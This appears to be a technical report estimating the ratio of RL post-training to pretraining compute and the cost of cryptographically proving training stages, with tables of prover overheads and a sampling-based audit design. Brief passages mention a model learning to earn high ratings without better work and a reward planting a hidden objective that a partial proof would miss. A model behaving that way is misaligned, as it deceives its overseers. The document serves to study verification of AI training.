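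Anthropic had made a similar correction before. It told a writer who had published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to the writer's note in Willison (2025).

Within a day, Vladimir Nesov cut his estimate of the compute used in the initial pretraining of Anthropic's Opus 4 models by a factor of four. In replies to backslashN, he explains that his earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP came from a guess of 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has confirmed neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens per parameter.

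A lower total can raise or lower r. Suppose an analyst assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of RL, but the true total was 10^26 FLOP.

| How the analyst corrects the estimate | Pretraining FLOP | RL FLOP | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both in proportion | 9.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 10% | 11 |
| Lower only pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 43% | 3.3 |
| Lower RL tenfold and pretraining to fit | 9.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 3% | 33 |

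Kaplan's statement is more useful for estimating the absolute amount of compute a proof needs. For a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a whole-run proof at a thousandfold overhead takes less than 10^29 operations, and a stage proof takes less than that whatever r is. However, Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

### The range for leading models in 2026

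| Source | What the estimate covers | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Most models before September 2024 | About 1% | About 101 |
| Epoch AI | o1 | Probably under 10% | Over 11 |
| Kourabi and Patel | Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | Probably under 5% | Over 21 |
| Kourabi and Patel | Qwen, around January 2026 | About 5% | 21 |
| Lambert, from SemiAnalysis | OpenAI and Anthropic company-wide, late 2026 | 786% | 1.13 |

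None of these estimates gives r for a particular model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. Kourabi and Patel say that Google increased post-training for Gemini 3 but still did little compared with its rivals, so even the leading laboratories may differ by a factor of ten or more. Together, the estimates are consistent with an r from about 5% to several hundred percent, or an S from about 21 down to nearly 1.

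For OpenAI and Anthropic, the corrected company-wide chart suggests an r of roughly 100% to 300%, and an S between 2 and 1.3. This is a guess about their typical model, and it depends on one chart whose method SemiAnalysis hasn't made public. Anthropic could replace much of the guesswork by publishing its own figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the things the public should be able to track, with outside evaluators checking the numbers. Those numbers would determine r only if Anthropic broke them down by model and by stage of training.

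## Experiments on dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Ord's argument about the returns to RL leaves open how the best split between pretraining and RL changes as budgets grow. Testing this requires many training runs with different splits, which would be too expensive with a frontier-sized model. Researchers have therefore used small models and tasks whose answers a program can check. Their results suggest that the best share for RL rises with the budget, but also that each set of tasks supports only a limited amount of useful RL.

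### The chess experiment

The most direct evidence comes from chess. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026, researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning, which consisted of possible continuations of the game written as moves. Finally, they ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

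For the main comparison, the researchers used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each pretrained with 8 to 11 different amounts of compute. They ran RL from these checkpoints, for 36 combinations in all. For any total compute budget, they could see whether a model did better with longer pretraining or with more RL.

At small budgets, the best split put nearly all the compute into pretraining, because a weak model gained too little from RL. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% of all compute for the 20-million-parameter model.

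The researchers then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score from its size, data and compute:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt. L is the model's loss after pretraining, N its number of parameters, T its number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL its RL compute in FLOP. The 20 stands for a reference level of 10^20 FLOP, so f(L) is the score after that much RL compute, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase.

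Pretraining affects both f and g in the formula. A lower pretraining loss L raises f, which the researchers fitted as about 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85L). Reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 therefore raises the score after 10^20 FLOP of RL from about 24% to 43%. More pretraining data also makes RL more productive, with ten times as many tokens adding about 1.7 percentage points to g. Ten times as many parameters add roughly one point.

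The researchers combined this law with a standard formula for pretraining loss to find the best split at each budget. They compared about 400 splits for each of 13 model sizes and 260 budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. RL's best share was about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, and it rose to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was best.

| Result | RL's best share of compute | S for a proof of RL alone |
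|---|---|---|
| 20M model, measured, smaller budgets | 5% | 20 |
| 20M model, measured, larger budgets | 32% | 3.1 |
| Fitted law, at the 50M model | About 20% | 5 |
| Fitted law, at the 680M model | About 28% | 3.6 |

A proof that also covered the supervised fine-tuning would have a lower S, especially at the smallest budgets, because the fine-tuning examples were the same for every model.

The score changes little near the best split, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. That trend is slow, since an almost fourteenfold increase in model size raised RL's share by only 8 percentage points. Post-training has grown much faster since InstructGPT, which suggests that the best share had long been well above 2% and developers were catching up with it. If so, growth should slow once they reach it.

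The chess shares are measured in operations, but developers pay for GPU-hours. Suppose a GPU-hour of RL performs half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, as at Denain and Wu's midpoints. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in either kind of compute, the best r in operations is then half what it would be if operations cost the same in both stages. At a share of 28%, r falls from 39% to 19%, and S rises from 3.6 to 6.1. Lower hardware efficiency in RL thus makes a stage proof look better relative to a whole-run proof, because developers have a reason to do fewer RL operations.

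### Why the chess law does not extend to frontier budgets

The largest budget in the fitted range is 10^21 FLOP. Composer 2.5's estimated total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40,000 times as large, and the law is unlikely to hold that far outside the range.

One reason is the law's shape. It is a straight line fitted to the middle of an S-shaped curve, because most of the RL runs ended before the gains levelled off. The line has no upper limit, so with enough compute the law predicts that a model will solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Following it would also mean still putting compute into RL at budgets where the real gains may have stopped. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already close to their limit, and their fitted gains from RL were low.

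The law was also less accurate for the largest model. When the researchers left out all runs of one size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, which is only 3.4 times the size of the next one down.

The benefit of more pretraining also runs out sooner in chess than in language. In the formula fitted to chess, ten times as much data removes almost four fifths of the loss caused by limited data, compared with about half under the usual exponent for language. A language developer may therefore have good reason to continue pretraining long after a chess developer would have switched to RL.

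The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about a billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and ran RL from each. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and longer pretraining made RL more productive. These results support both parts of the law for language, but not the 20–28% share, because that share depends on numbers fitted to chess.

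### How far RL can go on one set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues ran RL for long enough to see the gains level off. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a language model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems, and used the results to design a training method called ScaleRL. They describe the relationship between RL compute C and the score on unseen problems with an S-shaped curve:

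score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

The curve shows how quickly the gains from extra RL shrink. With B at about 2, as in one of the fits for ScaleRL, a model achieves 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute could add at most the remaining 1%.

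Different methods had different ceilings. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while repeated runs of the same method differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better at small budgets reached lower ceilings, so a laboratory that compares them only in short runs may choose the wrong one. Larger batches and longer responses slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling.

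A better base model also raises the ceiling. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. In the chess experiment, the smallest model ran long enough for the researchers to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. This is a reason to expect pretraining and RL to grow together. A laboratory that expanded only RL would approach the ceiling of its base model, and would then gain more by improving that model.

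A ceiling limits how much RL is worth doing on a fixed set of tasks, but new tasks can give the model more to learn. Khatri and colleagues also trained one model on mathematics and code together, and it improved at both along separate, predictable curves. If each subject justifies RL equal to 5% of pretraining compute before the gains level off, and training on one subject does little for the others, a developer with three subjects would have an r of 15% and an S of 7.7. A developer with twenty would have an r of 100% and an S of 2.

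There is some evidence for that assumption. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train 63 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models got better at mathematics tests outside the training set, but improved only slightly at programming and science. The larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

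Tan and colleagues fitted a power law whose only ceiling is a perfect score. This can be consistent with the S-shaped curve, because a power law can fit the part where the model is still improving quickly. Larger models learned more from each unit of RL compute, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because the same compute allowed more training steps. RL therefore doesn't keep getting more efficient as the base model grows, which is another reason to doubt that RL's best share of compute will rise indefinitely.

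### How many tasks a large RL run needs

A developer can reuse training problems a limited number of times. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant while using smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training problems without getting better at new ones.

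Cheng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 2,048, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. With 6,000 fairly easy problems, 512 rollouts per problem worked best at large budgets. With only 500 problems, the best number was 256, and a run with 512 overfitted. The best number was also lower on hard problems, since the model rarely succeeded and extra attempts often did not improve it.

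These figures give a rough idea of how many problems a developer needs for RL to use as much compute as pretraining. If a developer pretrains on 20 trillion tokens, an r of 100% requires 15 trillion tokens of rollouts at 8N operations per token. Using each problem 25 times, with 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each time, produces 4 million tokens per problem, so the developer would need 3.75 million problems. With 512 rollouts each time, about 117,000 problems would be enough, but it isn't clear that so many rollouts would be useful. Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem when they kept the total batch size fixed.

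Training on agentic tasks requires fewer problems because each rollout is longer. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, the number of problems falls from 3.75 million to 375,000. But each problem takes more work to build because the developer has to supply a working environment and a reliable test. Building hundreds of thousands of them is realistic mainly where a developer can generate them automatically, as Cursor does for coding.

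### A model in which RL's best share falls

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, from a mathematical model of training. In the model, a simple linear network learns during pretraining which features of the data matter. A one-layer classifier then uses those features to make yes-or-no decisions. The classifier first learns from labelled examples, some with wrong labels, which represents supervised fine-tuning. It then learns through RL, with a reward only when it makes several correct decisions in a row.

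A model that must make six decisions, each correct with probability P, earns the reward with probability P⁶. That is 1.6% for random guessing and 53% at 90% accuracy. This is why RL is wasteful for a weak model, as in the chess experiment. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it corrects each decision separately.

As the total budget grew, RL's best share rose at first and then fell. The fall may occur because, in this model, more fine-tuning also raises the accuracy that RL eventually reaches. But if compute only moves from RL to fine-tuning, S for a proof of all post-training doesn't change, since the proof has to cover both.

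Patel and colleagues also found that pretraining should get most of the compute, which would keep S above 2. This result depends heavily on how they counted pretraining. They assumed 1,000 updates, each using the entire dataset, while language models usually see most of their pretraining text once or a few times. The model also leaves out the resources needed to obtain correct labels, which favors fine-tuning over RL. It is mainly useful here as a counterexample, showing that RL's best share doesn't have to rise with the budget, even in a very simple setting.

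### From small models to frontier training

Some of these findings should apply to much larger models because the reasons for them don't depend on size. For example, a model of any size learns little from tasks it almost always fails or almost always solves. More pretraining helps with tasks that are too hard, and new tasks can replace those that are too easy.

These experiments don't establish the best percentage for a frontier model. Even ScaleRL's longest run used only about 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 5–20% of peak speed, which is hundreds of times less than Cursor's figures imply for Composer 2.5. The only experiments that measured the best way to split a fixed total budget used chess models with at most 680 million parameters.

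Experiments on tasks with checkable answers probably overstate how useful RL is for a general assistant. For an essay or legal advice, the developer needs people or another model to judge the result, and the model in training may learn to earn high ratings without producing better work. The experiments also measure only the skill that RL trains. Pretraining improves many skills at once, so a chess score understates its value to a developer who wants them all.

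Even within chess, the best split depends on how many attempts the model gets at each puzzle. RL greatly improved the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and longer pretraining often raised that chance more. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had been very unlikely before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A developer who plans to sample many answers and pick the best would therefore want less RL than these shares suggest.

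The experiments also assume that one developer supplies the compute for every stage and trains only one model, so the splits that worked best in them don't apply to Composer, which Cursor built on Moonshot's base model. A laboratory that builds several models on one base can justify more pretraining than the experiments suggest, since all of the models benefit.

### Mixing RL into pretraining

So far, RL has always come after pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested how early it could start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematical text, and ran RL from checkpoints along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as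 well on the first attempt as fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem and then running RL.

The 18% is a favorable figure. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, explains that the researchers ran RL on early checkpoints with four random seeds and reported the best result. Some of the other runs didn't improve at all on new problems, although their rewards during training looked nearly the same. RL also did worse than fine-tuning on harder competition problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. Using a model four times as large raised the scores but not the gain from RL.

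These results show that RL can work early, but they don't show that starting early is a good use of compute. Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, rather than giving each the same budget. The chess researchers compared equal budgets and found that starting RL from a weak checkpoint was usually worse.

Bansal and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training in every step, changing the weights by the average of an update from RL and an update from worked solutions. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this method gave the best chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, though RL alone did better on the first attempt. Unlike fine-tuning, it didn't harm the model's performance outside mathematics.

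*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns ordinary text into RL tasks. The model reads part of a document and reasons before predicting the next sentence. Another model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text. In a second version, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. Training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters this way raised its score by 8.1 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 6.6 on a mathematics competition. These gains are relative to the same model before this training, so they don't show whether ordinary pretraining with the same compute would have done better.

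The method could supply almost unlimited tasks, but it takes a great deal of compute. The model makes eight attempts at each sentence, and each attempt can be up to 8,192 tokens long. If attempts average 1,000 tokens and the sentence has 25 tokens, RL takes about 430 times as many operations as ordinary training on that sentence, not counting the judge's operations. Using the method on 0.25% of the pretraining text would therefore take about as much compute as all of pretraining.

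Li and colleagues still applied RL after ordinary pretraining and a short round of fine-tuning that taught the model to follow the instructions. A stage proof could begin with either the fine-tuning or the RL. But if developers used RL throughout pretraining, as some of these researchers suggest trying, there might be no separate stage left that takes little compute to prove. With the averaged updates, every step would contain a supervised part and an RL part, so a prover that skipped the RL part would have to ask the verifier to accept half of every weight change without proof.

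A developer could still prove only the last tenth of such a run. If every step took the same compute, S would be 10, but it would not measure how much RL the proof covered. The proof would miss the nine tenths of the RL done before the starting checkpoint, including any reward there that taught the model a hidden objective. S would depend on where the developer chose to start the proof rather than on the ratio of post-training to pretraining. This would be a problem for a regulator checking the original developer, but not for a bank whose contractor starts from a finished public model.

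## Measured costs of proving training steps

Whether a developer can produce a stage proof depends on the proving overhead, k. Researchers have measured k only on small networks or on single training steps of larger ones.

Kaizen, a recursive system published by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. A year earlier, Haochen Sun and colleagues had reported that zkDL took less than a second to prove a batch update for a network that also had 10 million parameters. Part of the gap comes from Kaizen's recursion. Networks with the same number of parameters can also require different amounts of arithmetic, because a network like VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image.

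### The fine-tuning systems

The systems for large language models prove only LoRA fine-tuning. Liao and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on one A100 GPU, with one text per training step. Akgül and colleagues ran Verifiable Fine-Tuning with texts of 2,048 tokens on a server with two to four GPUs. The rank in the table sets the size of the LoRA add-on.

| System | Model or adapter | Time to prove one step | Size |
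|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 122 s, plus 156 s for commitments | Commitments of 136 MB |
| VeriLoRA | OPT, 13 billion parameters | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | Commitments of 233 MB |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Rank 8 | 16.8 s | Proof of 220 KB |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Rank 16 | 31.2 s | Proof of 236 KB |

VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for every step, while Akgül and colleagues fold theirs into one. Folding 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, which adds almost no time to the 47 hours that proving them would take at rank 8. A laptop can check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in about 0.2 seconds.

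In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the fixed-point numbers and approximated functions used for the proof also made the model slightly worse, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2.2% at rank 8 and 2.9% at rank 16.

### Why the times are hard to compare

Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks roughly ten times faster than VeriLoRA, but it uses more GPUs. At rank 8, its 16.8 seconds amount to 34 to 67 GPU-seconds. Xia and colleagues list its base model's size as not reported, so we can't tell how much computation each step required.

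The two systems also prove different updates. Liao and colleagues describe adapters on one type of attention matrix and plain gradient descent. Akgül and colleagues cover AdamW, the usual optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every trainable weight.

A bigger concern is that Verifiable Fine-Tuning may not prove the whole training step. Doubling the adapter's rank from 8 to 16 raised its proving time by 86%. The same change would add little computation to ordinary LoRA training, where nearly all the arithmetic happens in the frozen model. Akgül and colleagues put the proof at a few million equations per step, growing with the size of the adapter and the work of attention. Xia and colleagues count about 10^13 multiplications in one forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A proof system doesn't need an equation for each multiplication, but it isn't clear how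 this one accounts for the frozen model's share. If it assumes some of that work was done correctly, the proof it produces in 16.8 seconds is weaker than a proof of the whole step.

The batch size is uncertain too. Akgül and colleagues give a standard batch of 64 texts, but they also count 10,000 steps as an epoch (one pass through the data), which would mean only 20 examples per step for their main training set of 200,000. The proving compute per token changes by a factor of 64 depending on whether a step proof covers one text or 64.

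Text length affects the cost as well. Xia and colleagues reran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model at several lengths:

| Tokens in the text | Time to prove one step | Time per token | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 0.59 s | 13.6 GB |
| 512 | 76 s | 0.15 s | 18.5 GB |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 0.12 s | 39.9 GB |

Longer texts take less time per token to prove here because opening the commitments to the frozen weights takes about 11.5 seconds at any length. Attention eventually cancels this advantage. Akgül and colleagues found that proving 4,096 tokens took 2.4 times as long as proving 2,048. If every further doubling had the same effect, a token in a 131,000-token rollout would take almost three times as long to prove as a token in a 2,048-token text. Ordinary training also slows down at such lengths, so k would rise by less.

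Memory may be the first limit on long rollouts. If VeriLoRA's memory use kept growing at the rate seen between 512 and 2,048 tokens, a 32,000-token rollout would need about 460 gigabytes, which would take six of the GPUs that Liao and colleagues used.

### The overhead of one step

Liao and colleagues found that a training step of the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds without a proof. Proving it took 122 seconds, so k is about 137. Including the commitments raises k to 312, but a developer can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment for every step. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, which is higher than either value of k for this model.

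Xia and colleagues list a much higher overhead of 11,100 for the 7-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens. This implies that an ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds, which is impossible for the whole model. A LoRA step takes about 4N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, instead of the usual 6N, because the frozen weights need no gradients. For 2,048 tokens, that is about 5.7 × 10^13 operations, which would take an A100 0.18 seconds at its peak 16-bit speed.

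But 23 milliseconds is plausible for one of the model's 32 layers. A whole step would then take about 0.73 seconds, and k would be about 350.

This correction assumes that the 253 seconds of proving covers all 32 layers, as Xia and colleagues' description of it as one fine-tuning step suggests. It may not, because VeriLoRA would then have to prove the forward and backward passes through each layer in about 8 seconds. The same researchers needed 48 seconds to prove only the forward pass through one layer with zkLLM, an earlier system for proving inference that uses similar cryptography. If the 253 seconds covers a single layer, the overhead of 11,100 is correct, and proving a whole step takes more than two hours.

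The calculations below use 350 because it fits Liao and colleagues' own timings better, but the true figure could be about 30 times higher.

### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate that proving inference takes about 5 × 10^5 times as long as running it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues repeat this figure as an overhead for training, although it was calculated for inference. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove inference with a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100, which Baker and colleagues treated as the time to prove one token. Ordinary inference on the same type of GPU produced 668 tokens per second, so the overhead is 803 × 668, or about 536,000.

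However, Xia and colleagues report that the 803 seconds covers a pass over 2,048 tokens. That is 0.39 seconds per token, which brings the overhead down to about 260.

The estimate of 260 times overhead is probably too low for training. It is based on a speed of 668 tokens per second, which appears to be for generating text and uses less than 6% of the chip's peak. Training makes much better use of the chip. At half the peak speed, an ordinary pass over 2,048 tokens would take 0.34 seconds, and the overhead would be about 2,400 times.

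zkLLM was slower when Xia and colleagues ran it. Extrapolating from one layer, they estimated that a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 25.5 minutes, an overhead of about 8,000 times on the same assumption. That figure may leave out some of the work a complete proof needs, because the version of the code they used accepted a proof even after someone changed the model's weights.

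The measured overheads for models of this size therefore range from roughly 100 to 10,000. Baker and colleagues' figure is at least 50 times too high to use as an estimate of k, though they were right that the overhead was enormous.

### When the growing share changes what is feasible

If proving a stage takes k times as much compute as running it, and the stage accounts for a share s of the run's compute, then the proof takes k·s times as much compute as the whole run. A developer willing to use at most a tenth of the run's compute on the proof needs k·s to be at most 0.1.

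At k = 5 × 10^5, the proof could cover only s = 2 × 10^-7 of the run. In a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is enough compute to fine-tune a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on about 11 million tokens. Proving a stage that makes up 1% of the run would take as much compute as 5,000 full training runs, and proving a 50% stage would take as much as 250,000. Neither is feasible, so the growth in post-training makes no practical difference to whether the stage can be proved.

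At k = 10, proving a fine-tuning stage that uses 1% of a run's compute takes a tenth as much compute as the whole run, and proving one that uses 50% takes five times as much as the whole run. In this case, proving the stage stops being practical as its share grows from 1% to 50%.

| Overhead, k | Cost of proving a 1% stage, in runs | Cost of proving a 50% stage, in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
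| 137 | 1.4 | 69 |
| 350 | 3.5 | 175 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 250,000 |

The range of k in which this growth matters depends on the proving budget. If the budget is a tenth of the run, a developer can prove a 1% stage but not a 50% stage when k is between 0.2 and 10. The range is 2 to 100 if the budget equals the whole run, and 20 to 1,000 if it is ten times the run. A proof that covers every operation is unlikely to have a k below 1, so values between 0.2 and 1 are realistic only for methods that prove a sample of the steps.

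VeriLoRA's overhead, a k of 137 to 350, falls within the last range but outside the first two. At that overhead, proving a stage that uses 1% of a run's compute would take more compute than the entire run, and few developers would do that for a frontier model. For such a model, the obstacle to a proof is still the overhead rather than the size of the stage.

InstructGPT shows that proving only the fine-tuning stage would have taken a lot of compute even when post-training was small. At k = 350, proving its supervised fine-tuning would have taken almost half as much compute as the whole training run, including GPT-3's pretraining, and proving its RL would have taken nearly six times as much as the whole run. Even under the old assumption that fine-tuning takes little compute, only the supervised part would have been practical to prove, and only for a developer with a generous budget.

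### From one step to a whole stage

A customer who pays for a small adapter cares about the price of the proof, not its ratio to someone else's pretraining run. VeriLoRA took 253 seconds to prove 5.7 × 10^13 operations, so one A100 can prove about 8 × 10^14 operations an hour. The table applies this rate to four pieces of training.

| Training to prove | Operations | GPU-hours for the proof |
|---|---|---|
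| A 7-billion-parameter adapter, 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens | 5.7 × 10^16 | 70 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, RL | 4.8 × 10^21 | 5.9 million |
| InstructGPT, both post-training runs | 5.6 × 10^21 | 6.8 million |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's part | 3.4 × 10^25 | 42 billion |

The adapter proof would cost about $140 at $2 per GPU-hour. It could also be quick, because the developer can save the state before each step and prove many steps at once on different GPUs. Even if the true overhead is 30 times higher, the proof would cost only about $4,500, which a bank might well pay to check a contractor's work.

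Checking the proof may be more inconvenient. Xia and colleagues measured about 40 seconds of verification per step at this length, so checking 1,000 separate steps would take about 11 hours. A system that folds its proofs would avoid having to check each step separately.

The Olmo figure covers only the 18.7 billion tokens that the RL system trained on, at 8N operations each. The proof would still take about 60 times as many GPU-hours as the RL, and nearly five times as many as all the recorded training of the model. The ratio of 60 is far below 350, even though the prover runs on older chips, because Olmo's RL used its GPUs very inefficiently.

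Proving Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 would take 100,000 A100s almost 48 years. If Cursor's 85% figure is a share of GPU-hours rather than operations, the amount to prove could be several times smaller, but the proof would still take years.

These RL estimates extrapolate VeriLoRA's rate beyond its measurements. RL of this kind updates every weight, so the prover has to handle more gradients and commit to the whole model again after each update. Liao and colleagues took 232 seconds to commit to a 7-billion-parameter model, which scales to about 18 minutes for Olmo's 32 billion. Over a thousand updates, these commitments would add only about 300 GPU-hours to a proof that already takes millions. Rollout length is a more serious problem, because nobody has measured a training proof for a large language model on texts of tens of thousands of tokens.

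### Faster provers in late 2026

The fastest system for a large model that Xia and colleagues reviewed in November 2026 comes from a company called Attestable, which reports proving inference with Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. zkLLM reached about 2.6 tokens per second on an A100, with a model less than half the size.

If the model uses all 31 billion parameters for each token, Attestable's prover covers about 1.2 × 10^16 operations per GPU-hour, or 14 times VeriLoRA's rate. Part of the improvement comes from the newer chip. If ordinary training runs at half the H100's peak speed, k would be about 150.

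At that rate, proving Olmo's RL would take about 400,000 GPU-hours, a third of what the model's training took. If Olmo's RL had used as many operations as its pretraining, the proof would take about 100 million GPU-hours. The growing share of post-training compute matters most in this situation, because proving the small stage is just about feasible and proving the large one isn't.

But Attestable's figure is for inference, and Xia and colleagues note that its prover works on eight-bit integer arithmetic. Training adds backward passes and usually needs higher precision, so its overhead could be several times higher.

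DeepProve, another inference prover, has a lower reported slowdown of 24 to 1,000 times, but its published results are for models with fewer than 300 million parameters. Xia and colleagues tried to run it on a 7-billion-parameter model and failed in every configuration. Liang and colleagues avoid much of the overhead by proving a value computed from the released weights instead of proving every training step.

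Faster hardware could lower k further, but speeding up one part of a prover often speeds up the whole proof only slightly. The Chimera system made the sumcheck step of its proof almost eight times faster, but the complete proof became at most 1.64 times faster. In VeriLoRA at 2,048 tokens, opening commitments takes 26% of the proving time, so even eliminating that work would make the proof only 1.35 times faster. Xia and colleagues made four software changes to zkLLM, which reduced the time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

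Reducing VeriLoRA's k from 350 to 10 would take a 35-fold improvement across the whole proof. TensorZKP, which uses the parts of a GPU designed for AI arithmetic, reported a 36-fold speedup over an ordinary GPU prover. That would be just enough, but its evaluation didn't include a neural network. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three were evaluated on neural networks, all of them for image recognition.

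## Proof designs that avoid proving every step

Faster provers reduce the compute needed to prove each step, but a developer could also prove fewer steps. It could prove a random sample of them, or prove only the finished model's test score. Several models could share one proof of their common pretraining, or the developer could prove just a short final stage. With all of these designs, the compute needed for a proof depends less on the compute the stage took, mostly because the verifier learns less.

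### Committing to every step and checking a few

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) propose that the trainer commit to all of its work as it goes, then prove only the parts that an auditor picks at random. Their design applies this sampling to pretraining at the largest scale. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that also use random challenges about particular training iterations.

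Before training, the trainer publishes the usual commitments to the data and starting weights, plus a commitment to a detailed description of the training step. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the trainer runs one step on them and proves that step. This shows that the description matches code that runs on the trainer's chips.

During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes in a chain that it can't reorder later. The auditor installs a device on the network cables that hashes the traffic between machines. Without this device, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened.

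The auditor chooses a random seed in advance but reveals it only once the chain is complete. The seed determines which steps, layers and matrix entries the trainer has to prove. If the trainer knew the seed earlier, it could cheat on the parts it wouldn't have to prove.

To answer a challenge, the trainer reloads the weights for that step, reruns it and gives the intermediate values to a checking program. This program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that the program ran correctly. The program confirms that the values match the published hashes, then recalculates randomly selected entries in each matrix product.

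If a fraction f of the entries are wrong, n random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. With 4,605 checks, the probability of missing an error in 1% of entries is about 10^-20, but an error in 0.01% of entries would be caught only about 37% of the time.

In exact arithmetic, a verifier can test a whole matrix product at once by multiplying it by a random vector. The test adds the numbers in a different order from the original computation. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the test would get a slightly different result and reject honest work. The program therefore checks individual entries, repeating each sampled sum in its original order, which takes about 90 equations per multiplication and addition.

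### The overhead of training and the cost of challenges

Some of the overhead falls on every training step, whether or not the auditor checks it. The GPUs run slower because they have to produce exactly the same result when the trainer repeats a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter model at 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. They expect hashing to add another 0.5–1.5%, though the version they tested added 1.6–3.3%. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they put the total at about 2–10% of the cost of training.

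This overhead is proportional to the size of the stage, so doubling the RL doubles the overhead. It may also be higher for RL because rollouts are long. If the slowdown kept doubling with length, it would reach about 33% at 32,768 tokens.

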